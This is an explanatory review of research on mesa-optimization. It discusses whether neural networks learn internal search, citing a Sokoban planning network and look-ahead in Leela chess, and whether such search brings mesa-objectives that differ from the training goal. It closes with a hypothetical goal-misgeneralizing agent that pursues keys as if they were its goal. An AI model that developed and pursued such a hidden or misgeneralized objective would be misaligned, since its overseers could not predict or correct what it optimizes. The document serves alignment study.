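People often choose their actions by planning, so a model that predicts those actions may have to reason about planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that the model could then use the same mechanisms to plan its own actions. They expect tasks that benefit from modeling humans to be more likely to produce mesa-optimizers.

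The argument runs together three abilities. Imagine a model that predicts where a delivery driver will turn next:

- **Representing a goal:** the model keeps track of the driver's destination. It might combine this with a heuristic, such as that drivers usually turn toward where they are going.
- **Simulating planning:** the model works out a route from the driver's position to the destination and predicts the first turn.
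- **Planning for itself:** the model chooses its own outputs because they serve an objective of its own.

Simulating people's planning helps a model that represents their goals only if simpler predictions aren't good enough. People do many things out of habit, and a driver who takes the same road every morning is easy to predict without simulating how they choose a route. The model also needs enough computation to run the simulation.

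For the model to plan for itself, the planner must also accept goals other than the ones the model attributes to people, the model must have an objective to give the planner, and training must reward the model for acting on the resulting plan. A model whose only task is to predict the driver gets the best possible score by predicting correctly, so it has no obvious use for plans of its own, while a model that also drives a van can use them to decide how to drive.

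That model would save space by using one planner both to predict other drivers and to choose its own actions. This step therefore depends on the compression argument and shares its weaknesses. If gradient descent doesn't favor short descriptions, the model could just as well learn one set of heuristics for other drivers and another for itself. A researcher could look for a shared planner by disabling the part of a model that predicts other agents' plans and checking whether the model's own planning gets worse. Accurate predictions of what people want would show only that the model represents goals.

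One reader of the 2019 post questioned whether such a model would be an optimizer or merely contain one. If a policy decides when to use its planner for prediction and when for action, the planner looks more like a component of the policy. A coauthor replied that the whole arrangement would be learned and that the model could use its planner for either purpose. The reader still thought the distinction mattered. It affects where to look for a mesa-objective, since a planner used for prediction represents other people's goals, which may not guide the model's actions.

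### Human data and other agents

A model might also come to reason like a person because that is a good way to reproduce what people do. Another commenter on the post distinguished this from consulting a simulation of someone else, because the model itself would have humanlike goals and pursue them. It therefore wouldn't need to redirect a planner from prediction to action. The commenter wasn't sure how likely this was and thought it probably didn't apply to most training objectives, but found it more plausible for distinctly human tasks, such as judging criminal cases or writing fiction.

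The argument could apply to any training data that people produced, even if the task isn't to predict people. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model of humans may give a very good starting guess about such data. For example, a language model that continues a written argument may predict better if it tracks what the writer is trying to prove. It might even have to work out the next step as the writer would.

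If a developer then uses the model's text to control software, the software carries out the plan that the model predicted. The goal behind that plan may still belong to the imagined writer and change with the next prompt. Imitated planning can therefore lead to goal-directed behavior without giving the model a single lasting mesa-objective.

Other agents could create the same pressure. A reader who had written about failures in multi-party systems argued that any successful learner among other optimizers has to model them, whether they are people, trading programs, or game opponents. The reader added that such models are always approximate, which creates further room for error.

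But competing against planners doesn't always require simulating their planning. Vendrov cites AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft system, which plays extremely well but very likely doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts. If so, it anticipates its opponents well enough with learned responses.

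## What trained networks do: search, heuristics and mixtures of the two

Researchers can't tell from AlphaStar's games alone whether it searches, but smaller networks are easier to study. Researchers can vary how many tasks a network trains on and see whether its method changes, or look inside it for the steps of a search.

### More tasks, more general methods

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, to work out hidden rules from examples. Each rule was a list of ten weights. Each input was a list of ten numbers, and its answer was the sum of those numbers after each was multiplied by its weight. The network was given up to 50 inputs, with answers to all but the last, and had to predict the missing answer.

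Each list of weights corresponds to a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training rules all came from a cap around one pole, and the researchers widened the cap in steps of 15 degrees until it covered the whole sphere. Networks trained on caps reaching less than about 120 degrees from the pole did well on new rules from inside the cap but poorly on distant ones. Networks trained on wider caps did about equally well everywhere, even near the opposite pole. With noisy answers, the threshold rose to about 135 degrees. In ten dimensions, a 120-degree cap already covers about 94 percent of the sphere.

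The number of tasks matters as well as their spread. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, trained small transformers to predict the next symbol in documents made from 64 symbols. Each document had a topic, which set how often each symbol appeared. With 32 topics, the network memorized them, and on new topics it did worse than it would have by treating all symbols as equally likely. With 8,192 topics, it used a rule that works for any topic:

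probability of a symbol = (times it has appeared + 1) ÷ (symbols so far + 64)

The general rule can be temporary, because a network given enough training text memorizes its topics and loses its ability to handle new ones. By Cagnetta and Christensen's theory, this takes many more training symbols than the number of topics times the size of the vocabulary. That product is about 2,000 for 32 topics and 524,000 for 8,192 topics. The toy model is similar in that a larger training budget leaves more tuning for each instance. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, saw networks shift between memorizing and generalizing in three kinds of task, and could predict the shift by weighing how well each strategy fit the data against how complex it was.

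None of these general methods has to be search. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, traced one of them through a two-layer network trained on sequences from Markov chains, in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current one. After training on enough different chains, the network's first layer linked each state to the one before it. The second layer found earlier appearances of the current state and counted which states had followed them. This works for chains the network has never seen, even though the network never scores rival predictions.

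In regression, it is less clear whether the networks search. Past the threshold, the networks that Goddard and colleagues trained were about as accurate as least squares, the standard way to fit such weights to data. Least squares has an exact formula that computes the weights directly from the examples, without trying any out, much like Gauss-Jordan elimination. But a program can also reach the same answer by repeatedly adjusting a guess to reduce the error, which is closer to the 2019 definition of an optimizer. Researchers disagree about which method transformers use, and accuracy alone can't settle it because both give the same answer. The experiments support the claim that variety favors general methods, but they don't show whether those methods search.

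### A network that plans in Sokoban

The Sokoban network is much better evidence of search. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* examines a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards on 900,000 levels, without a simulator or a built-in planner. Its designers did give it a memory laid out like the board, and it runs its three layers three times before every move.

This memory has 96 channels, each a map of the board. The researchers found that 59 of them carry plans. For example, a high value on one square of a "right" channel means a box on that square will later go right.

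The network begins paths at both the boxes and the targets and extends them square by square, with a bias toward going straight. Where a path hits a wall, its value turns negative. The connections that extended the path then carry the negative value back along it, which erases the last few steps and allows another route to replace them. If two directions compete for the same square, each suppresses the other until only the stronger one remains.

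The researchers checked this account by interfering with the network. When they cut the connections between two competing directions, both routes stayed active. When they forced the values at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Erasing what the 59 plan-carrying channels had stored from earlier steps cut the solve rate by 57.6 percent, while doing the same to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5 percent. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, since erasing a random 37 of the 59 still cut the solve rate by 41.3 percent.

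The network had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, and on much larger ones its plans faded after 10 to 15 squares. Modestly increasing the weights that maintain the plan let it solve a 40-by-40 level, although the researchers had to add a small component to read off its moves because the original output layer only fits the smaller board. Its success on the larger board is hard to explain if the network had only memorized responses to particular positions. A larger increase in the weights, however, could leave the plan stuck in a loop.

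The researchers call the network a mesa-optimizer, and it does seem to generate routes and select among them. They found similar channels and connections in four other networks they trained separately. In the main network, the suppression between competing directions emerged within the first 1 percent of training. So gradient descent can find this kind of search, at least when the designers have already supplied a large part of what the algorithm needs by building a network that repeats the same local operation across a grid.

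Other recurrent agents behave as if they plan, but the evidence for search is weaker. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, built a survival game that generates a new arena for every episode, which should favor search. Their agents explored in widening loops, then took direct routes back to food they had found. A network could do this by comparing possible destinations, or by following a learned rule for when to return to each kind of place.

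### Look-ahead in chess

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* predicted that if an ordinary network could learn to play chess well without a built-in tree search, it would plausibly have to search something like a tree internally. The prediction assumed reasonable limits on the network's computation.

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero has a built-in tree search, but its network also plays well without it, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. The network chooses each move in a single pass through 15 layers. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network on about 22,500 puzzles that it could solve and a weaker network could not. A simple probe could predict the player's next move after the opponent's reply from the network's internal activity with 92 percent accuracy.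 The same method reached 15 percent on an untrained copy of the network.

The network also relied on this information. When Jenner and colleagues disturbed its activity on the square where the later move would land, the probability it gave the correct first move fell by the equivalent of a drop from 50 to 13 percent. This is look-ahead, because the network uses a future move to choose the present one. The researchers followed only one line of play in each puzzle, though, and didn't test whether the network compares several.

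Cruz (2025) took up that question in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. Cruz found traces of moves as far ahead as the seventh, counting both players' moves, though the most distant traces were weak. Cruz also tested 609 puzzles with two about equally good lines. Disturbing a later move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other, as expected if it were comparing the two. But the network might just recognize two familiar patterns that each favor a different first move, and Cruz couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

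Leela's training also makes it an imperfect test of the 2019 prediction. Its network learned to match how often a tree search had visited each possible move, so it was learning the conclusions of an outside search that had already compared the lines of play. A network that learned only from winning and losing would be a better test.

Even when the look-ahead works, the network may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at an earlier layer but not in the final answer. The look-ahead seemed to be working normally in these puzzles, but later layers increasingly favored safe play, and 87 percent of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice. Steering the network's activity away from giving weight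 to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7 percent of the lost solutions. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 more but fail 129 it had previously solved.

These puzzles are also the closest available test of how the network handles unfamiliar positions. Sandmann and colleagues think the positions probably never came up in training. When they ran the tree search used in training on these positions, it gave an average of 93 percent of its visits to the correct move, so training on them would have taught the network the right answer. Search is supposed to outperform heuristics in new situations, but here a heuristic that suited ordinary games overrode the correct answer found by the network's look-ahead. The researchers chose these puzzles because the network failed them, so the puzzles don't show how common such failures are. The network solved 88.6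 percent of the broader set. Cruz left a direct test on positions absent from the training data to future work.

### Language models that reason in writing

One reason Hubinger and colleagues gave for expecting heuristics is that running a model takes far less computation than training it. That reason is weaker for language models that write out long reasoning before answering. Each token (a word or part of a word) takes another pass through the network, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning uses roughly 10,000 times as many passes as one that answers with a single token. This leaves room for a long search, but doesn't show that the model actually compares alternatives. In a passing remark that they didn't test, Sandmann and colleagues describe reasoning models as guiding a search over possible chains of thought, with reinforcement learning training the successful chains back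 into the model. If the comparison is only between whole chains during training, the base optimizer is doing the searching. The model itself searches if, within its reasoning, it considers several options and picks the one that looks best.

### Heuristics that search has shaped

*Clarifying mesa-optimization*, a post from a 2022 program for new alignment researchers, argues that networks mix heuristics with fragments of search. Its example is a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who has no time to search through possible moves and relies instead on habits formed over years of slow search. On this view, researchers who look for a separate search module will probably not find one, and models will get better at planning gradually.

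The post's main reason is that a tree search repeats the same step many times, so a network without loops would need a copy of the procedure in every layer. Like Vendrov, the post predicts that heuristics will make better use of that space. It also predicts that networks trained on mazes, chess, or packing problems won't rediscover the standard algorithms, and that a general language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though the same tree search could play both.

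Leela's network fits this description well. It learned from the results of slow searches and answers in one pass, much like the grandmaster. It also seems to have several specialized mechanisms. Cruz found that one component matters most when checkmate is near and another when it isn't. The safe habits that override correct solutions are further evidence of a mixture.

The Sokoban network doesn't fit the post's argument, since it applies the same few operations over and over. The post says that networks with more recurrence would require rethinking the whole argument. That exception now covers many systems, including language models that read back their own reasoning. The low end of the post's spectrum of potentially dangerous planning is models that "think step by step", and the middle is models that can also store plans in a powerful memory.

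### From search to a goal

Finding search inside a network doesn't show that it has a clear goal. "Risks from Learned Optimization" assumes that search gives a system enough structure to expect a coherent objective. It calls this assumption reasonable in a footnote, but notes that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for one.

A network's abilities and its objective may not be separate parts. If they were, a researcher could replace the objective and leave the planning skill intact. In the Sokoban network, they are at least partly mixed together. The agent loses 0.1 points with every move, so training rewards short routes, but the strength of a path in the network's memory doesn't reflect its length. The network usually chooses short paths because they connect first. The researchers gave it a head start on two paths, one of 13 squares and one of 7, so that each needed only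 two more squares. It chose the longer one. Its usual preference for short routes comes from how the search runs, so editing a stored score wouldn't change it.

Even people may not meet the 2019 definition of an optimizer if it requires an explicitly represented objective, because the brain presumably has no part that stores an objective for the rest of the brain to maximize.

Leela's network doesn't always choose the move it rates best. Besides choosing moves, it estimates each side's chances of winning. In 97 percent of the puzzles with lost solutions, it rated the player's chances higher after the correct move than after the move it chose. Someone who took this estimate to be the network's objective would mispredict its move in nearly all of these puzzles. The network is only a tentative counterexample to the footnote's assumption, because researchers have yet to show that it searches.

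Search isn't necessary for a goal to misgeneralize, either. Suppose a game rewards an agent for opening chests, each chest requires a key, and keys are scarce during training. A small network without search could learn to head for the nearest key. In a level with far more keys than chests, it would keep collecting keys it didn't need, as if keys were its goal. Ruling out search would not prevent this. But if a wall stood between the agent and a key, the simple rule might leave it stuck, while an agent that could plan would find a way around.
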